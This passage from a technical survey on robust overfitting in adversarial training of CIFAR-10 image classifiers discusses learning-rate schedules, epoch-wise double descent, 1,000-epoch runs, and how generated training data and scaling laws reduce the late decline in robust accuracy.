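If robust overfitting is caused by the sudden cut in the learning rate, lowering the rate gradually should reduce it. Rice and colleagues tried four alternatives to the usual piecewise schedule when training a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

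| Schedule | Learning rate | Epochs | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 100 and 0.001 from epoch 150 | 200 | Jumps to 53.3%, the highest peak of the five, then declines |
| Multiple-step | Starts at 0.1 and drops by 0.01 every 50 epochs, down to 0.01 | 500 | Smoother curve, lower peak, then declines |
| Linear | 0.1 until epoch 100, falls steadily to 0.01 by epoch 150, then stays there | 200 | Smoother curve, lower peak, then declines |
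| Cosine | Falls from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve | 200 | Smoother curve, lower peak, then declines |
| Cyclic | Rises from 0 to 0.2 by epoch 80, then falls to 0 | 200 | Lower peak, reached near the end |

Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the linear and cosine runs and saw a severe decline after about epoch 130. By then, the linear schedule has lowered the learning rate to 0.046 and the cosine schedule to 0.027. In the runs with different cuts, the decline was tiny at a learning rate of 0.067 and large at 0.025. Together, these results place the start of the decline on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate very roughly between 0.03 and 0.05, for this optimizer and batch size.

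Under the cyclic schedule, Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy improved and then stalled both while the learning rate was rising and while it was falling. They attributed the stalls to robust overfitting, even though the best checkpoint came near the end of the run, leaving almost no best-final gap. When they stretched the schedule to 300 epochs, both the best and the final accuracy got worse. This decline would hardly show up in the best-final gap of a single run, so finding it required comparing runs of different lengths.

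Smooth schedules may have a lower peak only for individual checkpoints. Using averaged weights, Wang, Li and colleagues spread each learning rate cut over 50 epochs and reached 50.6% (cosine) and 50.7% (linear) under AutoAttack, compared with 49.9% for sudden cuts. Final accuracy was still below 45% in all three cases. A sudden cut probably helps a single checkpoint by letting the weights settle before much overfitting occurs, and averaging provides some of the same benefit without a cut.

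*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports a similar result for a one-cycle schedule. The curves became smoother, but the loss on attacked test images still rose late in training. The decline eased only when a squared loss replaced the usual cross-entropy.

### Tuning the cut

Rice and colleagues also tuned the piecewise schedule to see how high its peak could go. They left out the last 50 epochs, since most of the damage comes soon after the first cut. The rate after that cut made a clear difference:

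| Rate after epoch 100 | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50.7% |
| 0.03 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 (usual) | 53.3% |
| 0.008 | 53.9% |
| 0.006 | 54.0% |

*PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD-10 at 8/255, from Rice and colleagues.*

None of the other settings helped. Cutting the learning rate earlier, between epochs 60 and 90, gave peaks of 52.6% to 53.1%. Starting it at 0.08 instead of 0.1 changed nothing, while starting it at 0.5 lowered the peak to 49.0%.

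The best setting gained only 0.7 points over the usual one, and each setting was run only once. But the peak rises with each step down the table, which would be unlikely if the learning rate had no effect. Robust accuracy declined after the peak in every tuned run, including the one that cut the rate only to 0.05. For an ordinary checkpoint, then, a deeper cut raises the peak but, according to the results of Wang, Li and colleagues, also makes the later fall larger.

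### Runs that end before the decline

A short run can end near its peak robust accuracy and so appear immune to robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues trained a network with FGSM for 50 epochs, using a cyclic schedule with a maximum learning rate of 0.2, and it ended at 46.8% robust accuracy. Their 200-epoch FGSM run peaked at about the same level, 46.3%, but later fell to 40.2%.

FGSM training on a cyclic schedule can still overfit. With more epochs robust overfitting returned, and with fewer the final network was worse. Choosing the number of epochs is therefore a form of early stopping, and it needs a validation set just as choosing a checkpoint does. It is also less convenient than choosing a checkpoint, because the learning rate reaches zero at the end of a cyclic run, so trying a longer run means starting again with a stretched schedule.

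Rice and colleagues used TRADES to train a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet on 100-epoch and 200-epoch schedules. Only the ResNet-18 on the 100-epoch schedule avoided a decline, so neither a small network nor a short schedule was enough to prevent one by itself. The short schedule gave the ResNet-18 only 25 epochs after the first learning rate cut, compared with 100 on the long one. A larger network probably fits its attacked training images faster and so needs fewer epochs at a low learning rate before it declines. The Wide ResNet still declined less on the short schedule, because training had not converged. On the long schedule, its robust accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.4%.

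Some schedules that seem to prevent the decline do so by effectively ending training early. Wu and colleagues halved the learning rate after every epoch from epoch 75 onwards and describe this as an early-stopped version of the TRADES schedule. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1, the remaining epochs together can move the weights about as far as one more epoch at the full rate.

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, likewise argue that a better schedule can greatly reduce overfitting. They adversarially fine-tune a normally trained network with a "slow start, fast decay" learning rate, which takes 8 to 10 times less computation than full adversarial training. Their networks were more robust than those given full adversarial training, but with so little adversarial training, the benefit may come from stopping before overfitting sets in rather than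 from the shape of the schedule.

An experiment can show that no decline occurs only if it keeps training, at a learning rate that still changes the network, well past the point where a comparable run declines. Wang, Li and colleagues did this by combining a smaller cut in the learning rate with a penalty for departing from the predictions of the averaged network. They also pasted patches of training images into one another to make the images harder to memorize. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.2% after 200 epochs to 51.3% after 500, so training for many epochs is not harmful in itself.

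However, the method works by limiting how closely the model fits the training images. Without the pasted patches, robust training accuracy reached only 65% by epoch 200, compared with more than 80% for plain PGD training. The late drop in robust test accuracy remains a problem in standard practice. In 2026, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* still called it a central failure mode of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

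### Training length in theory

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, derive a limit on the generalization gap that depends directly on the length of training. They ask how much the trained network could change if one training image were different. If it could change a lot, it may depend too heavily on individual images. For a loss that is convex in the weights, the expected gap between robust test loss and robust training loss is at most

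$$\Big(2LL_z\,\varepsilon+\frac{2L^2}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

Here α_t is the learning rate at step t, T is the number of steps, n is the number of training images and ε is the perturbation budget. The constant L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and L_z limits how fast the gradient changes with the image. In ordinary training ε is zero, so only the second term remains, and it is small when the training set is large. The first term does not shrink with more data, but it grows with the budget and the sum of the learning rates. The theory therefore allows a larger gap when either the budget or the training time increases.

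But the sum of the learning rates doesn't fit the timing of the decline. In the reference run, the first 100 epochs contribute 100 × 0.1 = 10 to the sum, and the last 100 contribute 50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.55, so about 95% of the limit builds up before robust accuracy starts to fall. A run of 200 epochs at a constant 0.1 has a sum of 20, almost twice that of the reference run, but shows no decline. Neither case contradicts the result, because it is only an upper limit, but it can't explain why the decline starts when the rate drops. The result also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

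Fu and Wang (2023) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* that a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model during adversarial training, and for squared loss they derive how it changes over time. After long enough training, it becomes the network that ordinary training would have produced and loses the benefit of adversarial training. Real runs stop far short of that point. The reference run still had 48.6% robust accuracy at 8/255 at the end, whereas an ordinarily trained network has almost none.

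### How the perturbed training data change

In adversarial training, the perturbed images change from epoch to epoch because the attack targets the current network. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, examined whether these images become harder to learn from.

They saved checkpoints during PGD training. For each checkpoint, they attacked every training and test image once and stored the perturbed images. They then trained a new network from scratch on the stored training images, using standard training until it made no training errors, and tested it on the stored test images. The perturbations were the new network's only connection to the old one. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

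| Data set | Earlier checkpoint | Accuracy of the new network | Later checkpoint | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 96.4% | 120 | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 | 81% | 120 | 51.0% |
| ImageNet, reduced to ten classes | 20 | 78.4% | 60 | 61.5% |

*Results of Tian and Mao. These are accuracies on the stored test images, not robust accuracies. Budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for the ImageNet subset.*

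The new network's accuracy dropped just as the original run's robust generalization gap rose sharply. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, the gap stayed small and the new networks stayed accurate throughout. On CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay gave a smaller gap and perturbed images that were easier to learn from.

Tian and Mao link the change to what they call local dispersion, which they measure by starting the attack from two random points near the same image and comparing how far apart the results are. As training went on, the perturbations became smaller on average, but the results spread out in more directions. They prove an upper bound on the new network's generalization gap that increases with this dispersion. But both results must stay within the perturbation budget, so going from no dispersion to the maximum can raise the bound by a factor of at most about 2.4, while the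 error on CIFAR-10 rose more than sixfold, from 3.6% to 23.9%.

The high accuracy at the early checkpoint suggests that the perturbations themselves may help reveal the class. The perturbed images were no harder to classify than clean CIFAR-10 images, on which ordinary training gives about 96% accuracy. PGD uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, for test images as well as training images. If the perturbations follow a consistent pattern for each class, a new network can learn to recognize the class from that pattern. Later perturbations vary more and would reveal less about the class, so part of the drop may reflect the loss of this clue rather than the pictures themselves becoming harder to classify.

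The experiment also does not establish the direction of cause and effect. Tian and Mao suspect that the perturbations spread out because the decision boundary becomes more complex as the network memorizes training images, which would make the harder data partly a result of overfitting. They also compare their measure with the robust generalization gap rather than the fall in robust test accuracy, so they do not show that harder data cause the fall.

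The number of epochs alone is a poor measure of how far training has progressed. If two networks train for 120 epochs but only one has its learning rate cut at epoch 100, they may have learned from quite different perturbed images.

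## Epoch-wise double descent: what happens after a thousand epochs

Most adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10 stop after about 200 epochs, by which point robust accuracy has fallen from its peak. In ordinary training on partly mislabelled images, test accuracy can decline similarly and then recover if training continues for long enough. This is called epoch-wise double descent, because test error falls, rises and falls again. Researchers disagree about whether robust overfitting is the early part of the same pattern.

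### The recovery in ordinary training

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, gave up to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label, fixed throughout training. They trained ResNet-18s of many widths for up to 4,000 epochs, using Adam with a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay.

When 20% of the labels were wrong, the course of test error during training depended on network size. In large networks, test error fell, rose as the networks came close to fitting every training label, and then fell again. Medium-sized networks could only just fit the training set by the end of the run, and their test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. Small networks never fit the training set, and their test error fell throughout.

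To explain all three outcomes, Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no errors, though in practice they allow an average error of about 10%. Longer training raises this complexity, as does a larger network. They hypothesize that raising it helps when it is well below or well above the size of the training set, and may hurt when the two are about equal. The reasoning is the same as for model-wise double descent. A network that can barely fit its training set fits it erratically, while one with capacity to spare can memorize the wrong labels and still do well on new pictures.

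The pattern appeared with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, under three learning rate schedules, and in a run with weight decay. However, it did not appear on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 without added label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues doubt that random errors are essential. They argue that wrong labels following a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn would have the same effect, because the cause is a mismatch between the labels and the network. On this view, correctly labelled data could also produce double descent if something else made the labels hard to fit.

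Two later papers support parts of this account. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), convolutional networks trained with 20% wrong labels recovered within 4,000 epochs only if they were wide enough to fit the training set. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) describes a method that starts revising the training targets at epoch 40. Test error fell steadily after that, with only a slight hump from the earlier epochs, which suggests that fitting wrong labels causes the hump.

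### Two noise thresholds

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) study a linear model that is trained by gradient descent on random data and is simple enough to solve exactly. The data vary a lot in some directions, or features, and little in others, and gradient descent learns the high-variance features first. Their central assumption is that label noise affects only features with at least average variance, so the low-variance features, which are learned later, are clean.

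Their formula for the expected test error can be rearranged to show the contribution of each noisy feature after t training steps:

$$a^2+\frac{\sigma}{x}\,(1-a)^2,\qquad a=(1-\gamma x)^t$$

Here x is the variance of the feature, γ the learning rate and σ the strength of the noise. The quantity a starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the network learns the feature. The first term is the signal the network has not yet learned, and the second is the noise it has learned. A clean feature contributes only a².

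Suppose that σ/x is 0.5 for a noisy feature. Its error falls from 1 to 0.33, then climbs to 0.5 as the network fits the noise. Suppose the network also learns a clean feature, but so slowly that its error is still near 1 at that point. The total error falls from 2 to about 1.33, rises to about 1.5, and then drops to 0.5 once the network has learned the clean feature, so training to the end is best here.

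With σ/x at 3, the noisy feature's error falls to 0.75 and then climbs to 3. The total error still has two descents, but it ends at 3, well above the early minimum of about 1.75, so stopping early is better. With σ/x at 0.1, the noisy feature's error rises by less than 0.01 after its minimum. Unless the clean feature is learned extremely slowly, its steady improvement outweighs this rise and the total error keeps falling.

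The full model therefore has two thresholds. Below the lower one, there is no double descent. Between the two, test error falls twice and is lowest at the end. Above the higher one, test error may still fall twice, but the early minimum is lower than the later one. Double descent also requires the number of features to be close to the number of training examples, because otherwise few features are slow enough to produce a late improvement.

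Stephenson and Lee looked for the same thresholds in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, averaging ten runs for each setting. With less than 2.5% wrong labels, no network showed double descent. At 2.5%, a small hump appeared in the test error, about as large as its random fluctuations. With 2.5% to 5% wrong labels, a network of standard width reached its lowest error at the end of training. At 10%, its error still came back down, but not to its early minimum.

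The higher threshold probably depends on more than the data. Nakkiran and colleagues report that with 10% wrong labels, error at the end of training can be lower than at its first minimum, but Stephenson and Lee found early stopping to be better at the same noise level. Nakkiran and colleagues trained their ResNets with Adam, which may account for the difference.

Two interventions by Stephenson and Lee support the idea that slow but useful features cause the second descent. When they reduced the training images to their 100 largest principal components, which removes fine detail, double descent disappeared, but the network also became less accurate. They also took networks from different points in training and replaced the last layer's weights with an estimate of their values after endless training. Double descent disappeared at every noise level from 0 to 40%, and test error was as low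 as before or lower. They see this as a counterexample to the complexity hypothesis, because the network's ability to fit the training set still grew past the critical point without producing a hump in test error.

### Two readings of the robust decline

Rice and colleagues argue that robust overfitting and double descent are separate, because longer training lowered robust accuracy at every network width they tried. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) agrees and says robust overfitting contradicts epoch-wise double descent. Dong, Liu and Shang argue that the decline is the early part of an epoch-wise double descent, and that the usual runs are too short to show the rest. If implicit label noise means that adversarial training is effectively training with wrong labels, robust accuracy should eventually recover in a large enough network.

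These positions conflict less than they seem to, since the longest schedule that Rice and colleagues list has 500 epochs. Many runs may also end too soon to show a recovery under the complexity hypothesis, which places the turning point where the network fits nearly all its training examples. The PGD-trained 18-layer network of Wang, Li and colleagues had a robust training accuracy of a little over 80% after 200 epochs. If the working criterion of 90% also applies to attacked images, this network had not reached the point where a recovery could begin.

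There is also some evidence that adversarial training behaves like training with noisy labels. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet-18s adversarially for 800 epochs on 25,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0. Robust test error had a prominent peak at intermediate network sizes (model-wise double descent), whereas ordinary training of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 produced such a peak only when some labels were wrong. They did not report how robust error changed during these runs, so the experiment does not show whether it falls a second time.

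Stephenson and Lee's model gives a reason to doubt that a recovery will occur. It produces a second descent only because the slow features are clean. When noise affects all features equally, the model has no epoch-wise double descent at any noise level. In adversarial training, the slow features may well be the noisiest, because a perturbation of fixed size can easily swamp a feature that varies little between pictures while barely changing one that varies a lot. If so, the model gives no reason to expect a recovery. Dong, Liu and Shang do not measure which features their implicit label noise affects, so this remains open.

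### The 1,000-epoch runs

Dong, Liu and Shang tested their prediction by running PGD training on CIFAR-10 far longer than usual. They used the full training set, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, using momentum of 0.9, batches of 128 images, a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay or other regularization. They measured robust accuracy on the test images with the same PGD-10 attack.

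The robust accuracy of a WRN-28-5 showed the familiar peak and decline, then rose again "after 1,000 epochs", according to the paper. A medium-sized network's robust error followed a U-curve, so its accuracy declined and did not recover. A small network improved throughout. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same three outcomes in ordinary training with wrong labels, and this match is the best evidence for treating the two phenomena as one. A general tendency for accuracy to rise in long runs would not explain why the medium-sized network failed to recover.

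The recovery did not depend on the Wide ResNet design, since a PreAct ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 (a shallower version of VGG-19) also recovered. All three networks have between 9 and 11 million parameters. VGG-11 took longer to recover, which Dong, Liu and Shang attribute to its weaker overall performance.

The paper's runs with different perturbation budgets and image qualities used only 5,000 training images and the Adam optimizer, as did its ordinary training on images perturbed in advance. With this ordinary training, test error also fell a second time when the perturbations were large. This suggests that the second drop does not need an attacker that keeps adapting to the network.

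With batches of 128, training for 1,000 epochs takes about 391,000 weight updates on the full training set but only about 40,000 on 5,000 images. The usual 200-epoch recipe takes about 78,000 on the full set. The runs on 5,000 images are therefore longer than usual only in how often the network sees each image. They support the claim that the decline and recovery depend on the perturbation budget, but they can't show how long a network needs to recover on all of CIFAR-10.

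### How the schedule can hide a recovery

Dong, Liu and Shang also tried three schedules that change the learning rate over 1,000 epochs. Robust accuracy recovered when the rate followed a cosine curve from 0.1 to 0, and when it rose to 0.2 over 400 epochs and then fell to 0. It did not recover under piecewise decay, which cut the rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 500. They suggest that the tiny learning rate late in training may delay the recovery beyond the end of the run.

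Adding up the learning rate over all epochs gives a rough idea of how far each run could move the weights.

| Run | Epochs | Sum of learning rates | Recovery after the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual piecewise schedule, Rice and colleagues | 200 | 10.6 | No |
| Piecewise, Dong, Liu and Shang | 1,000 | 14.5 | No |
| Multiple-step, Rice and colleagues | 500 | 27.5 | No |
| Cosine, Dong, Liu and Shang | 1,000 | 50 | Yes |
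| Cyclic, Dong, Liu and Shang | 1,000 | 100 | Yes |
| Constant 0.1, Dong, Liu and Shang | 1,000 | 100 | Yes |

*CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The sums are calculated from the schedules. The runs of Rice and colleagues used weight decay and a PreAct ResNet-18.*

The runs with the three largest sums recovered and the others did not, which fits a delay. By this measure, 1,000 epochs of piecewise decay are equivalent to only 145 epochs at the constant rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, the piecewise run would need about 85,000 more epochs to catch up with the constant-rate run. If the explanation is right, a network on the standard schedule would recover only after more training than anyone would attempt. This makes the explanation almost impossible to test on the schedule where researchers first described robust overfitting.

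The sum of learning rates is a crude measure, however, and one result contradicts it. Wang, Li and colleagues also trained for 1,000 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.1, but their network never declined. Weight decay may explain the difference. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network, so the overall size of most weights hardly affects the output, and an update of a given size matters less as the weights grow. Weight decay keeps them from growing. Without it, a constant learning rate can act like a falling one, and a low effective rate seems to bring on the decline. Wang, Li and colleagues also used a different network, so confirming this explanation would require a run that changes only weight decay.

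The absence of weight decay is therefore a serious limitation of the result. Nakkiran and colleagues found that ordinary training can show epoch-wise double descent with weight decay, but their training data included random wrong labels and no adversarial examples. It is unknown whether an adversarially trained network with the usual weight decay of 0.0005 would ever fit its attacked images closely enough to recover.

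### Training on or stopping early

A second rise in robust accuracy is useful in practice only if it exceeds the first peak. Dong, Liu and Shang plot the long runs without giving accuracy figures, and they do not claim that the WRN-28-5 regains its early peak. Their argument requires only that the decline eventually reverses.

Even a full return to that peak would not justify long training. A run at a constant learning rate of 0.1 misses the jump in robust accuracy that follows the usual cut at epoch 100, so its early peak is probably lower than the usual recipe's best checkpoint. The recovered network would have to beat that checkpoint, which takes about a tenth of the computation.

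Stephenson and Lee's thresholds don't favour long training either. In their experiments, stopping at the early minimum was already better than training to the end with 10% wrong labels, the level in Dong, Liu and Shang's cat example. By the same thresholds, training to the end would be better with implicit noise of 3% or 4%, but nobody knows the true amount on CIFAR-10.

Early stopping therefore remains the better choice on present evidence. This is consistent with the double-descent reading, because a second descent need not reach as low an error as the first. If correct, that reading changes the explanation of robust overfitting more than the advice on how to train.

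### Whether a weak attack could exaggerate the recovery

Another weakness of the long runs is that Dong, Liu and Shang measured them only with PGD-10. They used AutoAttack for their main results, but those runs lasted 160 epochs or fewer. A recent dispute about ordinary training shows how misleading PGD can become after very long training.

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports that networks trained without adversarial attacks become robust long after they have fit their training data, and calls this delayed robustness. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced the late rise under PGD and then tested stronger attacks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for a million updates. With cross-entropy loss, its robust accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.06 (about 15/255) rose suddenly late in training, but it was practically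 zero under an attack that first rescaled the network's outputs.

Van den Beemt and colleagues trace the illusion to two numerical problems. The first is the rounding problem that Croce and Hein found in PGD with cross-entropy loss, which long training makes worse by pushing the class scores further apart. The second comes from Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. When the gradients become tiny, the updates can become large enough to destabilize training. On MNIST, using 64-bit arithmetic removed the late rise with cross-entropy loss, and limiting Adam's scaling removed it with squared loss. On CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss, 64-bit arithmetic only delayed the rise.

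The main runs of Dong, Liu and Shang share some of the risk factors, including very long training, no weight decay and evaluation with plain PGD. But several differences make it unlikely that the recovery is entirely an illusion. These runs used stochastic gradient descent, so the problem with Adam could affect only the runs on 5,000 images. Wide ResNets also normally have batch normalization, and the late rise under PGD did not occur in ordinary training with batch normalization. Finally, adversarial training attacks the network at every update, which makes it harder for the network to become overconfident on every picture. Still, PGD-10 could overstate the recovery by several points. Running AutoAttack on the early peak, the low point and the final checkpoint would show how much of the recovery is real.

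### Work since 2024

No replication of the 1,000-epoch adversarial runs appears to have been published between 2024 and 2026, and research on epoch-wise double descent and robust overfitting has mostly continued separately. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) studies ordinary training with wrong labels. The earlier explanations it lists include label noise combined with features learned at different speeds, and parts of a network that learn at different speeds. Wei and colleagues cite label noise as one explanation of robust overfitting, but describe only a gradual decline late in training.

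*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve double descent. It attributes the decline in robust accuracy to the curvature of the loss (how sharply the loss changes as the weights move) combined with the random noise in stochastic gradient descent. After the learning rate is cut, the weights settle into a narrower region, which at first raises robust accuracy. But curvature keeps growing as training continues, and eventually the same small fluctuations in the weights cause a larger drop in robust accuracy on new images.

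This account explains the jump and the decline after a learning rate cut, but it explains a recovery only if curvature later falls. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* finds that a related quantity, the sensitivity of a network's output to small changes in the image, rises and falls along with test error in ordinary training with wrong labels. Measuring both curvature and sensitivity throughout a 1,000-epoch adversarial run would help to separate the explanations. If curvature kept rising while robust accuracy recovered under AutoAttack, that would be evidence against the curvature account. If both quantities fell during the recovery, the two accounts could describe different stages of the same process.

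## More training data: when longer training and larger networks keep helping

Most runs described so far use no more than the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so a long run repeats each image hundreds of times. With more distinct images, the same number of weight updates repeats each image less often, and the decline in robust accuracy shrinks and eventually disappears. Longer training then improves robust accuracy, and enlarging the network improves it by more than it does with less data.

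### Half a million pseudo-labelled images

Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images from TinyImages, a large collection of small web images, to the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinarily trained classifier labeled the new images, and these labels are called pseudo-labels because no person assigned them. Half of each training batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new images. Over 200 epochs, a PreAct ResNet-18 would therefore train on each CIFAR-10 image 200 times but on each new one only about 20 times.

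In this run, robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 59.8% and had a final average of 52.9% ± 4.3. Most of this 6.9-point gap came from fluctuation, as robust accuracy varied by almost 10 points even after the training error had levelled off.

Clean accuracy also suggests that the network's overall performance was fluctuating, not just its robustness. Clean accuracy usually rises a little during robust overfitting, but here it was 82.8% at the best checkpoint and averaged 77.0% at the end, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. With that much variation, a five-epoch average is uncertain by about 2 points, so these figures can't rule out a small decline. The flat smoothed curve is better evidence against a decline.

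The extra images made the best checkpoint 6.5 points more robust. Rice and colleagues found no other method that improved significantly on early stopping. Altering the existing images helped much less. Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, gave a peak robust accuracy of 53.3% and a final one of 51.2%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 53.7% and 50.9%. Both narrowed the gap between peak and final accuracy, but neither raised the peak by more than half a point.

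### Generated images and the end of the decline

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then generate new ones from pure noise. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model called EDM to generate up to 50 million CIFAR-10-style images. EDM was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the experiment added no new photographs. They had EDM generate each image for a chosen class, which then served as the image's label.

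The experiments separated the number of distinct images from the amount of training. Every epoch used 50,000 images, 15,000 from CIFAR-10 and 35,000 from the generated set. A 400-epoch run therefore drew 14 million generated images, with repeats if the set was smaller than that. The network was a WRN-28-10, trained with TRADES and evaluated using a running average of its weights.

| Generated images | Average times each was drawn | Best epoch | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap |
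|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 55.66% | 46.47% | 9.19 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 56.96% | 50.02% | 6.94 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 59.85% | 54.95% | 4.90 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 61.69% | 60.32% | 1.37 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 63.85% | 63.69% | 0.16 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 64.67% | 64.50% | 0.17 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 65.35% | 65.23% | 0.12 |

*CIFAR-10, PGD-40 at 8/255, from Wang, Pang and colleagues. The second column is calculated.*

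With more generated images, robust accuracy peaked later and fell less afterward. From 500,000 images on, the fall was no larger than chance could produce, given that robust accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.12 points across five repeated runs. Accuracy under AutoAttack followed the same pattern, falling 9.08 points without generated images and not at all with 500,000. The schedule can't explain the difference, because the run without generated images was just as long and its accuracy declined steeply.

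Adding generated images also made the network fit its training images less closely. Without generated images, its robust training accuracy ended nearly 60 points above its robust test accuracy. Adding them lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy.

Beyond 500,000 images, robust accuracy rose by only another 1.5 points. Wang, Pang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the network's limited capacity. Training length also matters, because 400 epochs are too few to use every image in a set of 20 or 50 million.

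Robust accuracy also depends on the quality of the generated images. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. When EDM took 5 denoising steps per image, the FID was 35.5, and a network trained with a million such images reached 57.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With 20 steps, the FID was 1.8 and robust accuracy was 63.4%.

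### Longer runs and larger networks

Wang, Pang and colleagues also varied the length of training, using batches of 2,048 images. Without generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best AutoAttack accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%, and both runs ended below 45%. With 20 million generated images, final accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 65.6% after 800, 67.1% after 1,600 and 67.3% after 2,400. In these runs, the gap between the best and final checkpoints never exceeded 0.3 points.

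In the longest run, a fifth of each epoch came from CIFAR-10, so the network saw each original image about 480 times. In the shorter run without generated images, the network saw each image only 400 times but lost almost 10 points. Seeing an image hundreds of times is therefore not enough to cause the decline. The generated images seem to keep the network from reducing its loss by memorizing the originals, perhaps because what it learns from the originals must also work on millions of other images.

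The runs without generated images peaked at epochs 86 and 88, when the learning rate was still close to its maximum of 0.2. In the earlier runs, the decline began at a lower rate, about 0.03 to 0.05, but those runs used batches of 128 instead of 2,048. A common rule of thumb scales the learning rate with the batch size, which makes 0.2 here comparable to about 0.01 with batches of 128. By that rule, the rate here was low enough from the start for a decline to begin.

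Increasing network size helped more when there were more images. With 1 million generated images, going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 63.4% to 65.5%. With 50 million, it rose from 67.2% to 70.7%. In the second comparison, the larger network trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 1,600, but the smaller one gained almost nothing from training beyond 1,600. On CIFAR-100, the gain from the larger network grew from 3.0 to 3.8 points, but under an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 on CIFAR-10, it stayed at 1.2 points.

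### A scaling law for robust loss

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 to work out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. Their Wide ResNets had between 6 and 316 million parameters and trained on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. In the runs used to fit the scaling laws, the network trained on almost every image only once, so memorizing individual images could have helped it little.

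They fitted a formula for the test loss, a mixture of clean loss and loss under PGD-40. It can be written as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss from too small a network, the second is the loss from too few images, and the third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more images can lower. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and η = 0.16. Doubling the number of parameters or images therefore shrinks the corresponding term by only about 15%. A worse generator raises the floor and, because ζ is negative, leaves less to gain from additional images.

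Training takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. For a fixed number C of these operations, the loss is lowest when a small percentage increase in N would reduce it by as much as the same percentage increase in D. Solving for that point gives

$$N^{*}=G\Big(\frac{C}{7822}\Big)^{a},\qquad D^{*}=\frac{1}{G}\Big(\frac{C}{7822}\Big)^{b},\qquad a=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta},\quad b=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

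where G is a constant that depends on the fitted values. Bartoldson and colleagues obtain a = 0.48 and b = 0.52. With ten times the computation, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and the data set about 3.3 times as large. A second method, which reads the best combination directly from the training curves, gives the network a somewhat larger share, with exponents of 0.56 and 0.43 for one of the better generators. With the worst generator, this method gives 0.73 and 0.27, since additional poor images are worth little.

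By this rule, Wang, Pang and colleagues used too large a network for their computation when they set the earlier record of 70.69%. Their network had 267 million parameters and trained on 100 million images, counting repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation, which is enough to train a network with 79 million parameters on about 340 million images, and reached 71.59% with a network of that size. Better generators may account for part of the gain. But when Bartoldson and colleagues kept computation fixed and increased network size, robust accuracy fell, which supports the rule.

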